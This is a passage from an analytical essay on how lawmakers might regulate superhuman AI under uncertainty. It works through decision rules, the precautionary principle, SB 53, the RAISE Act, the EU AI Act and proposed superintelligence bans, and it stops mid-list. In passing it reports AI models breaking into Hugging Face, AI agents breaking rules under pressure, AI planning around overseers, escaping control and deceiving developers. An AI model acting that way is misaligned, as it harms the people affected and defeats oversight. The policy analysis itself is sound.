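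If the singularity comes and nobody has prepared, he expects inequality to grow exponentially and much of the workforce to become unemployable. He thinks the resulting disruption would almost certainly destroy democracy. But if the sceptics are right, nobody needs to do anything.

Rubin compares this with climate change, about which, he writes, specialists disagreed for around three decades. During that time governments could have built renewable energy sources, mass transit and intelligent buildings. Cities would have gained from better trains even if the climate had stayed the same. He therefore recommends measures that would at least soften a crisis if it came and that meanwhile bring immediate benefits "or only minor detriments". For the singularity he suggests:

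- retraining unemployed workers for service jobs
- more funding for the arts and other fulfilling pursuits
- education that prepares people for leisure as well as for work

This approach is attractive because lawmakers can justify a measure that leaves people better off in every case without knowing the probabilities. But Rubin's measures suit his own version of the danger. Retraining for service jobs would help only as long as AI did not take over those jobs, and arts funding would do nothing to stop an AI that had escaped human control. Better computer security for hospitals and power stations might suit that danger better, and it would protect them from ordinary criminals even if no AI escaped.

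### A worked choice

Suppose a lawmaker must choose between doing nothing, taking modest measures like Rubin's, and banning the development of superhuman AI. The table gives invented payoffs for each choice, in units of benefit to society, if the danger is illusory and if it is real. The conclusions below depend on these numbers.

| Policy | Danger illusory | Danger real | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
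| Do nothing | 100 | −1,000 | 950 |
| Modest measures | 105 | −600 | 550 |
| Ban | 20 | −50 | 85 |

The modest measures bring a side benefit of 5 if the danger is not real and prevent part of the harm if it is. The ban prevents nearly all the harm but gives up most of AI's potential benefits.

**Expected value.** The usual rule is to multiply each payoff by its probability and add the results. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, doing nothing is worth 100 − 1,100*p*, modest measures are worth 105 − 705*p*, and the ban is worth 20 − 70*p*. Modest measures beat doing nothing whatever *p* is, because they have the better payoff in both columns. The ban beats modest measures when *p* is above 85/635, or about 13%.

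The lawmaker therefore doesn't need to know *p* exactly. If all credible estimates lay between 1% and 10%, she could choose modest measures even if the experts still disagreed. Sunstein recommends this kind of "breakeven" analysis for bounded uncertainty. It fails when the range of estimates includes the threshold, as it does for the two specialists above. She would choose modest measures if she used their geometric average of 2.2%, but a ban if she used their ordinary average of 25%.

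A lawmaker with no estimate might treat both columns as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. That makes *p* 50%, and the ban wins easily. But if she listed nine harmless futures alongside the catastrophe and treated all ten as equally likely, *p* would be 10% and modest measures would win. Sunstein calls the principle "essentially arbitrary".

Under the **maximin** rule, lawmakers ignore probabilities and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −1,000, −600 and −50, so they would choose the ban, whose worst outcome is −50.

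The **minimax regret** rule picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between the most the lawmaker could have got in a given world and what she did get. If she bans AI and the danger is illusory, she gets 20 when she could have had 105, a regret of 85. If she takes modest measures and the danger is real, she gets −600 when she could have had −50, a regret of 550. The rule again picks the ban.

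The last two rules agree here, but they can disagree. Suppose a harmless AI were worth far more, so that the values in the first column were 1,000 for doing nothing and 1,005 for modest measures. Lawmakers using maximin would still choose the ban, because that rule doesn't count the lost benefits. But the ban's largest regret would rise to 985, so lawmakers using minimax regret would switch to modest measures.

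A small change to the payoffs also matters for Rubin's argument. If the modest measures did slight net harm, with a payoff of 95 in the first column instead of 105, doing nothing would be the best policy whenever *p* was below 5/405, or about 1.2%. Modest measures would be best between 1.2% and 12%, and a ban above 12%. Rubin's phrase about minor detriments allows such measures, so a lawmaker who wants to adopt one still needs at least a rough idea of the probability.

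### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein discusses at length, defends maximin with an example. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot. Option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, B seems the sensible choice.

Gardiner borrows his conditions for using maximin from John Rawls. Maximin makes sense when people cannot assign probabilities, they care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option, and the other options might lead to something they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible.

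Superhuman AI plausibly meets all of these except the one about gains. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Defenders of a ban can weaken this point by banning only systems that surpass humans at nearly everything, which would let people keep AI that reads scans and designs drugs. People would then give up less, but how much less depends on whether the narrower systems could deliver most of the benefits, which is also uncertain.

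Sunstein argues that the decision depends on how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and on how much people lose by avoiding it. He imagines a technology that could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would ban it, which seems absurd when society could easily bear the loss. Extinction is different because society could not recover from it.

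Sunstein also gives a reason for humility about applying the rule. Gardiner thought it suited genetically modified crops, and in 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

### Precaution and irreversible harm

Lawmakers more often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong version. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002) gives the 1992 Rio Declaration as an example of the weak version. Under the declaration, governments may not cite a lack of "full scientific certainty" to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. Sunstein finds this sensible. It would stop a lawmaker from rejecting Rubin's measures merely because experts disagree, but it would not help her decide whether to go further, because she cannot judge whether a ban is cost-effective without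 some idea of the probabilities.

The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the technology. Fenwick and his co-authors quote a description of the government as a "risk gatekeeper" that decides, before an activity starts, whether its proponents have shown it to be safe. Nobody can currently show that a superhuman AI would be safe, so the strong version would effectively ban it until somebody can.

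In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) proposed taking precautions against the worst case when the outcome could be catastrophic. He gave three grounds. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters when it is unlikely. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits long after they have left office. And sometimes nobody can assign a probability. The first two grounds apply even when the probability is known, because in those cases the principle corrects predictable mistakes by voters and politicians.

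Irreversible harm calls for a somewhat different precaution. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argued that regulators who know little about such a harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share next year.

A lawmaker can use the table to calculate what such an option is worth. Suppose *p* is 20%. If she has to choose today, her best policy is the ban, with an expected value of 6. Suppose instead that a one-year pause in development would reveal whether the danger is real. She could then take modest measures if it is illusory and get 105, or impose the ban if it is real and get −50. The expected value is 80% of 105 minus 20% of 50, which is 74. That is 68 more than she can expect if she chooses today, so she should be willing to accept losses of up to 68 from the pause itself.

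A lawmaker who spends money to wait a year would waste it if she learned nothing in that time. She also has to pause the technology, not just the legislation, because if developers continue while she waits, the harm may occur before she can act.

Precaution also causes irreversible losses. Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time only runs forward. If a pause in AI development delays a cure, the patients who die in the meantime are lost permanently. He therefore distinguishes losing the flexibility to choose later from losing something irreplaceable. Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses. Many of the losses from a pause would be grave, but people would still be there to change the policy.

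### What precaution can get wrong

Sunstein objects to the strong precautionary principle mainly because it forbids every course of action, including inaction. A superhuman AI might kill millions of people, but banning it might also let millions die, for instance in a pandemic that the AI would have stopped. Since neither the developer nor the government can prove that its choice is safe, the principle forbids both building the AI and banning it. People who think the principle offers clear guidance are usually considering only one of the two dangers.

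This is a decisive objection to the principle as a general rule, but lawmakers can still compare the dangers. They can ask which catastrophe is more credible, which is larger, and which they could still do something about once it has begun.

Another objection is that tiny chances of enormous harm could dictate policy. Suppose the lawmaker counts all the future generations who would never be born, and so multiplies the harm under the other two policies by a million, while the harm from the ban stays at 50. The ban then has a higher expected value than modest measures if *p* is above about one in seven million. By that reasoning, anyone with a frightening enough story could get almost anything banned. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem with an unarmed mugger who gets Pascal's wallet by promising a reward tomorrow large enough to outweigh Pascal's doubts, however strong they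 are.

Gardiner's requirement that a threat be credible is meant to exclude such stories. But as Sunstein notes, the requirement still depends on probability, because anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic is judging it to be very unlikely. A ban also has a tiny chance of leading to extinction, by depriving people of a defence they later needed, so very small probabilities aren't a safe basis for choosing either side. A case for restricting superhuman AI is much more persuasive if it rests on evidence that the threat is credible, such as AI agents already breaking rules under pressure, than if it relies only on the probability being above zero.

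A ban might cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. If it drove careful companies out of the field and left superhuman AI to secret projects or reckless governments, its payoff when the danger is real might be −700 instead of −50. Modest measures would then be better than the ban in both columns, so the ban would be the wrong choice under expected value, maximin and minimax regret. The case for a ban in the original table therefore depends mostly on the assumption that it would work, which anyone drafting one would have to defend.

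### Algorithmic black swans

In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) worries that governments may in practice be more likely to neglect rare disasters than to give them too much weight. The essayist Nassim Taleb used "black swan" for an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact, and seems explainable once it has happened. Kolt applies the term to large-scale harm from unsafe AI. In one of his examples, criminals exploit a flaw in AI that controls aviation systems, kill at least as many people as died on 11 September 2001, and set off a war.

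A disaster that legislators already discuss is not strictly a black swan, and Taleb objected when people called the COVID-19 pandemic one. But Kolt's explanation of why law overlooks such harms applies whatever we call them. AI companies do not pay for harm that is spread thinly across society. Conventional risk analysis encourages officials to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. Lawmakers also tend to think of harm as something that happens to individuals. Canada's draft AI law defined it as injury, property damage or economic loss to "an individual", which would leave out damage to an election.

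The European Union's AI Act addresses "systemic risk", but defines it by effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable". Kolt and colleagues observe in their article on complexity that this definition largely leaves out how failures spread unpredictably between connected systems. They give the example of AI running the water supply that cools the data centres AI depends on.

Kolt proposes five principles. Regulators should try to anticipate large-scale harm, use several different strategies, choose methods that still work when AI is widespread, keep testing new rules, and give extra weight to worst cases. He rejects strict precaution because it ignores what people lose by not using a technology, and because heavy restrictions could slow research that would make AI safer. He is more sympathetic to maximin, but only where nobody can assign probabilities.

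Kolt does not say how much extra weight the worst cases should get. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak defends counting worse outcomes more heavily while still giving some weight to better ones. One way to do this is to square the probability of the better outcome. In the original table, a 90% chance that the danger is illusory would then count as 81%, and the ban would overtake modest measures when the chance of real danger reached about 7%, instead of 13%. This rule is more moderate than maximin because the benefits of AI still count. But it requires a probability, so it is more useful to a lawmaker who is unusually worried about disasters than to one who has no estimate of how likely they are.

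Using several strategies helps even when lawmakers can't estimate the probabilities, as long as the strategies don't share a weakness. Zucca's AI companies shared one because they all ran on the same model. A regulator who doesn't know how often a safety test fails can still see that three copies of it are less useful than three different tests.

Kolt also wants regulators to test whether their methods work. He imagines a government that pays people to report flaws in high-risk AI systems, varies the rewards at random to see which produce the best reports, and secretly plants flaws to see whether anyone finds them. Such tests would show which strategies catch familiar problems but would reveal less about black swans, because officials can plant only the kinds of flaw they have already thought of.

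## Must law act before the harm appears?

A regulator who wants to know how superhuman AI would really go wrong might prefer to wait. Most law has developed by waiting. Somebody gets hurt, a court or legislature responds, and the next person is a little safer. Several writers on AI think that waiting would be a mistake this time, and their reasons amount to an argument with four premises:

1. The first great harm may remove the chance to respond.
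2. Lawmaking is slower than the change in AI.
3. Legislators can write useful rules before the facts are in.
4. Acting early and wrongly costs less than acting late.

Rubin and Kolt both want lawmakers to prepare for harm that has not yet happened. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, comes closer to holding all four premises. He writes that problems get harder to stop as they grow, that legislators can pass rules now for advances that may never come, and that unregulated AI is more dangerous than unregulated toys, cars and medicine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, has recently come to accept the last premise. He endorses a Californian bill to slow AI research, but says he would not have done so a year earlier because he would have feared that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks AI could be less than a year from improving itself, and that the risk of a bad law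 is worth taking.

### Testing the premises

Most harms leave the law able to respond, and smaller harms usually come before great ones. In 1937 an untested medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. AI has already caused smaller harms. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Courts and legislatures could still respond after the break-in.

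Small accidents help prevent a disaster only if somebody learns from them in time and the disaster resembles them. An AI that could plan around its overseers might cause no small accidents before a large one. A disaster without such warning is credible for AI that escapes human control, but implausible for most other harm from AI, such as libel or car crashes.

Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which is known as the pacing problem. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, illustrate it with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risks of their uses, and general-purpose models, which have no particular use, did not fit. Legislators could add rules for these models only because they were still negotiating the Act. Reuel and Undheim think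 that if the models had taken off after the Act passed, it might have been largely ineffective against them. The example is good evidence of the pacing problem, but it also complicates the case for early laws, because an AI Act passed promptly in 2021 would have missed general-purpose models, its most important target.

Legislatures can also act quickly once harm is visible. In March 2020 many governments closed schools and shops within days because people were already dying. Under the anticipation argument, lawmakers should not wait for deaths before they act.

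Lawmakers can write useful rules before they know which harm will appear. In *Governing the Rule Space*, an article on quantum technologies, Uricchio and Scagliola (2026) quote with approval the Italian economist Luigi Einaudi's advice to governments to "first acquire knowledge, then discuss, then decide". Yet they favour anticipation, by which they mean building institutions that can respond to many futures rather than predicting one. The American drug law of 1938 worked that way. It required companies to show the government that a new drug was safe, without specifying the particular dangers. Congress had never heard of thalidomide when it passed the law, but in 1960 and 1961 an official used the law to keep the drug off the American market because the company's safety evidence did not satisfy her.

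This example supports the premise more for disclosure rules than for safety standards. Chemists and doctors knew roughly how to test a drug, but nobody knows what test would show that a superhuman AI was safe. A legislature can therefore sensibly require developers to disclose what they find, but it would have to guess at a safety standard.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that lawmakers face a dilemma with any new technology. Early on they can change it easily, but they don't know what needs changing. By the time they know, people have built their lives and businesses around it, and change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

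Skladany describes the same dilemma without naming Collingridge, and adds that a legislature that acts late may face a new class of billionaires ready to capture the regulators. Supporters of early action argue that late control lacks power, but they still need to address the problem that early control lacks knowledge. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can easily correct. With superhuman AI, acting late could be worse than he imagined, since control might become impossible instead of merely expensive.

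The remaining premise, that early mistakes are less harmful, depends on how far society could undo each mistake. Different rules for deciding under uncertainty also give different answers. The premise further assumes that legislators will notice a bad law and repeal it, which the most thorough recent critic of early lawmaking doubts.

### Dickinson's case for doing less

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the American law professor Dickinson (2026) argues that protecting the future from law is more important than future-proofing the law. He thinks that societies marvel at each new invention, then fear it, then regulate it.

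The Catholic Church at first called the printing press a "divine art", but after the Reformation it demanded approval before publication and drew up a list of forbidden books. In England the Crown punished seditious authors, but by the time officials found a pamphlet, printers had already spread too many copies for punishment to undo the harm. The Crown therefore licensed printers and had censors read books in advance. This reasoning was an early form of the anticipation argument. Both authorities claimed to be protecting the public, but Dickinson thinks they were largely protecting themselves.

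His second case is comic books, which the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed in 1954 for juvenile delinquency, violence and sexual perversion. The US Senate held hearings, and publishers tried to avoid regulation by adopting a "voluntary" code that for decades restricted what American comics could show.

Lifts are the case closest to AI safety, because the danger was real. Ropes frayed and cabins fell. In 1854 Elisha Otis demonstrated his new safety brake in New York by standing on a raised platform while the rope was cut, and the brake held. People remained nervous, and a department store that installed a passenger lift in 1857 removed it because customers refused to ride. According to Dickinson, courts handled lifts perfectly well with the old rule that people must take reasonable care. Legislatures wrote special rules anyway. Many states forbade anyone under eighteen to operate a lift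 that went faster than 200 feet a minute. New York barred women from operating one before seven in the morning. Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

Dickinson thinks the common law, which judges develop case by case, can handle AI as it handled lifts. Defamation law has never required the defendant to have composed the words, so it can apply to a seemingly new kind of wrong, such as ChatGPT's false statement that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. An American phone company was liable for printing a repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". Similarly, a developer can be liable if it designed its model badly, or if it learns of a false statement and keeps publishing it.

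Self-driving cars are a harder case, because sometimes nobody can find out why the software made the car swerve. Dickinson suggests that courts could presume the manufacturer was careless and make it prove otherwise, hold it strictly liable, or leave the victim to rely on her own insurance. He admits that these cases strain the law, but sees no need for a new statute.

He gives several reasons to expect legislatures to do worse than judges:

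- *The knowledge problem.* Good rules depend on facts scattered among thousands of engineers, companies and users. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Dickinson argues that no legislature can collect them all, and the faster a technology changes, the sooner its information is out of date.
- *Regulatory capture.* A few large companies have much to gain from a favourable rule, while the cost to each member of the public is too small to fight over. Rules meant to restrain the companies may end up protecting them. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small platform Bluesky withdrew from the state and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.
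- *Ossification.* Agencies must go through so many procedures to change a rule that they stop trying. Old rules stay on the books, and officials govern through informal guidance, for which they are less accountable.

Dickinson concludes that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general". He does not say that it should never happen.

His history is less one-sided than his conclusion. In a footnote on lifts, he mentions statutes that required safety clutches and automatic doors, which were surely good laws. In another, he concedes that the main danger is that the legislative process invites capture and locks in outdated technology, rather than that legislators will choose unwise safety standards. He also chose panics that look foolish in hindsight. The history of leaded petrol supports the opposite conclusion, since public-health experts warned against it in the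 1920s and the United States finished removing it from cars only in 1996.

### Harms that a court could not repair

The common law develops rules about accidents by deciding cases after they happen. This requires victims who survive to sue, a defendant who can pay, and enough similar accidents for one ruling to prevent the next. Falling lifts met these conditions: one cabin could hurt only the people in it, and every owner in the city could read about the verdict. An AI that escaped human control might meet none of them. Courts can compensate people for a broken leg or a ruined reputation, but damages would not bring back a population or a government.

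Dickinson argues that AI does not differ enough from older technologies to require radical changes in law. His argument is persuasive for the harms he discusses, all of which a court can compensate, but it gives little guidance on a harm that happens only once.

Judges can sometimes order a defendant to stop conduct that is about to cause serious harm. A neighbour could seek such an order against a company storing explosives in a shed. Getting one against an AI developer would be much harder, because the plaintiff would need evidence that the system was dangerous, and most of that evidence is in the developer's files.

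Still, legislators may be sure that an escaped AI would cause irreparable harm and not know which rule would prevent it, so the knowledge problem remains even where the comparison with lifts fails. Capture also remains a problem, though it may work differently from the way Dickinson expects. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the tech industry weakened California's law on advanced AI. Companies there got a lighter rule rather than one that crushed their smaller rivals.

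### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the anticipation argument on different grounds. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argued that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did. Laboratories may invent new methods quickly, but people then have to build products from them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took some forty years to reorganise around electric motors. If AI spreads at that speed, society will see problems coming and legislators can respond.

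They also doubted that superintelligence is a useful idea. They wrote that people should worry about how much power an AI system has, and that people can limit that power however clever the system is. They opposed restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if those companies failed. They preferred resilience, including better defences against hacking and fraud, and supported reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers.

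In November 2025 they published a joint article with the "AI 2027" group, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. Both groups accepted that much stronger AI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

That concession matters because the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe are shortest inside the companies that build AI. A hospital may need years to adopt a new model, while the developer's own researchers can use it the day it works. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August 2026 suggests how short that delay can be. Slow adoption elsewhere would give legislators time to deal with AI in hospitals, but perhaps not with AI that improves AI.

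### Laws that wait for a signal

Skladany would address both halves of Collingridge's dilemma by passing laws now that take effect only if something measurable happens. For example, extra unemployment benefits would start automatically if job losses mount, while different rules would apply if AI creates jobs instead. He also proposes sliding scales, under which safety duties grow as models become more powerful. Some AI companies have made similar promises, such as adding a safeguard once a model could help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction. Skladany considers these promises insufficient because they don't bind every company and carry no penalty.

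With a trigger, legislators don't have to predict whether an event will happen. They do have to think of it in advance and find a way to measure it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, contains a simple trigger, and its text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It works like this:

1. The developer counts the computing operations used to train a model, including later fine-tuning. Suppose it uses 50,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. The total passes 10^26 after about 58 days.
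2. Above 10^26 operations, the law classes the model as a "frontier model".
3. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer".
4. A large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report to the state.
5. If it fails to, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

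The rule can fail at any of these steps. Computing power is only a rough proxy for ability. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a company could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations in four years using about 6 × 10^24, well below the threshold. The developer does the counting itself, and the count covers training but not the computing a finished model uses to work on a problem. Reuel and Undheim warn that, under a similar European rule, companies may train just under the limit or split one system into several models.

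The revenue test has a different gap. A start-up with billions from investors but no sales would avoid the heavier duties, and one whose sales rose sharply in February would avoid them until the following January. The most important limit, though, is in the fourth step. Even if the measurements were perfect, developers would only have to produce documents, because nothing in SB 53 lets an official stop the training.

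A legislature could choose a trigger closer to the danger, such as AI leading half of a company's AI research. But Anthropic currently gets that figure from its own models, and a company that knew reaching 50% would bring a ban or a pause would have a strong incentive to measure the share as just below that.

### Three laws in force or about to be

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three American states that have enacted laws on frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois. New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the text published by the State Senate largely follows California's definitions. As first passed, the act also had a separate test for models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier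 AI Models* (2026) records that the governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. The European Union regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk" under the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 training operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | The same | More than 10^25 training operations creates a presumption of systemic risk |
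| Main duties | Publish and follow a risk plan; report on each new model; summarise risks from internal use, normally every three months | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure models against theft |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
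| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status, December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

A company with revenue of $20 billion could pay up to $600 million in Europe but no more than $1 million for a violation in California. California also penalizes developers for breaking their own risk plans, which might lead cautious developers to keep those plans vague.

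European officials also have broader powers. The European Commission can now evaluate AI models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, which may be too few (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Its parent body, the AI Office, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

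### What reporting duties miss

The case for reporting is that it reduces ignorance without requiring legislators to guess. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. SB 53 is meant to ease it by making companies disclose evidence that could inform later laws. The law extends to models that a company uses only internally, which is where an intelligence explosion would presumably begin. AEI, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

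The Hugging Face break-in was an early test, and SB 53 did not cover it, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The wording suggests why. California requires a report when a "critical safety incident" occurs, and there are four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage
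- loss of control that causes death or injury
- deception by a model against its own developer, outside a test designed to elicit it, that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

An AI that breaks into another company's computers, hurts nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage fits none of the first three definitions. It fits the fourth only if it also deceived its developer in the way that definition requires. Legislators set the threshold at grave harm, so the law missed the kind of early incident that lawmakers need to learn from. New York uses the same four definitions, so its shorter deadline would not have helped.

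The EU did no better. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. With a lower threshold for reporting, officials would have to read more reports, most of them about trivial matters. The extra work seems worthwhile, because officials may never learn of an incident that companies don't have to report.

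### Rules that change or expire

Legislators can respond to ossification by letting someone else update the rules. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature describes a version of SB 53 that would have let the Attorney General adjust which companies it covered. Under the enacted version, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes, so the legislature must pass any update. New York created an office that can make rules and, starting in 2028, must also recommend updates to the law.

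Europe has gone further. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission revise the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations to account for more efficient algorithms, although Reuel and Undheim criticised the Act for having no way to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. These powers are the best available answer to the problem of improving efficiency, but they let unelected officials decide who must comply and give companies fewer people to lobby.

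A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters of the law then have to show that it still makes sense, which answers Dickinson's complaint that bad rules linger. But legislators often renew temporary laws out of habit. The US Congress repeatedly extended surveillance powers it had granted temporarily in 2001, and some lapsed only in 2020. For AI, the more serious weakness is that the expiry date depends on the calendar rather than the technology. A law could expire just as it became necessary, and companies would know years ahead when to start lobbying against renewal.

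### Liability with compulsory insurance

An insurance scheme could partly satisfy both Dickinson's preference for courts and the advocates of early action. Judges would still decide who pays, and legislators wouldn't have to specify how to build a safe model. But if developers must insure themselves before releasing a system, they start paying for its risks before anybody gets hurt.

American nuclear power has worked roughly this way since 1957. Operators must buy private insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident costs more than the operator's own policy covers. Congress also capped their total liability, because no insurer would promise to pay for the worst case. AI insurers would face the same problem with less data, because insurers usually set premiums from past claims and there are none for a superhuman AI that escaped. A premium based on a guess could still discourage some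 recklessness, but it might not match the actual risk.

Neither American state has taken this route. California traded away liability provisions, according to Winshell, and New York's Act gives victims no new right to sue. Both states leave existing law on negligence and defective products in place.

### Amendment and pre-emption

The state laws may soon change or lose their force. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump signed an executive order targeting state regulation of AI, according to the National Law Review. Congress can override state statutes, though an executive order cannot repeal them. SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law if Congress overrides it.

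A bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act would, for three years after enactment, block state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports. It would set up a federal framework in their place. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December 2026.

California's legislators, by contrast, introduced a group of AI safety bills on 7 December for the session that begins in earnest in January (White 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Mowshowitz describes one, AB 1, as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been. SB 27, which he would not have endorsed a year earlier, would limit the share of computing power that developers devote to AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. Officials could adjust the limits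 over time. A third bill would impose an outright moratorium.

If Congress passed the draft as written, it could block much of this before it took effect.

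## Banning superintelligence by law

Some legislators want to forbid superintelligence outright. Such a ban is normally a criminal law, so its drafters have to specify the forbidden thing, the forbidden act, who can commit the offence, what that person must have known or intended, the penalty, and how a prosecutor could prove the case. This is easy for drugs. Heroin, for example, is a particular molecule, a police officer can see that someone possesses it, and a laboratory can test for it. Nobody has such a test for superintelligence, and a developer might build it without realising. The case for a ban under uncertainty assumes that the ban would work, which depends on how its drafters handle these points.

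### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. The bill defines this as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

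The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first of these tests while drafting. Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar's short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording might have banned products already on sale, because chatbots arguably match an ordinary person across a broad range of office work.

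The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning any system trained with at least 10^25 operations. The 50,000 chips that would take 58 days to reach California's threshold would reach this one in under six days. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. If opponents of the department refused to fund it, the pause would continue. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

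Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for officials to watch for, which would be much milder than a ban. Language models can already deceive people, so a strict ban on that ability would outlaw nearly all of them.

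Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them. The summary applies these penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules. In American criminal law an attempt normally requires intent, so a developer who accidentally created superintelligence while improving a coding tool might have a defence. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built. But a system that could disempower humanity could presumably resist destruction, so the ban has to stop people before they finish building one.

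*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop developing AI they could not operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Employees of several AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass. The bill has not passed, and unless Congress passes it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

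### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a campaign group that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

ControlAI's full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines the superintelligence it would ban as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, get round or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare AI with human intelligence.

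Nobody could safely test for that directly, so the draft relies mainly on what it calls precursors:

- *Resources*, which must include computing power. Designated suppliers would have to keep a register of customers and show it to the Home Secretary on request.
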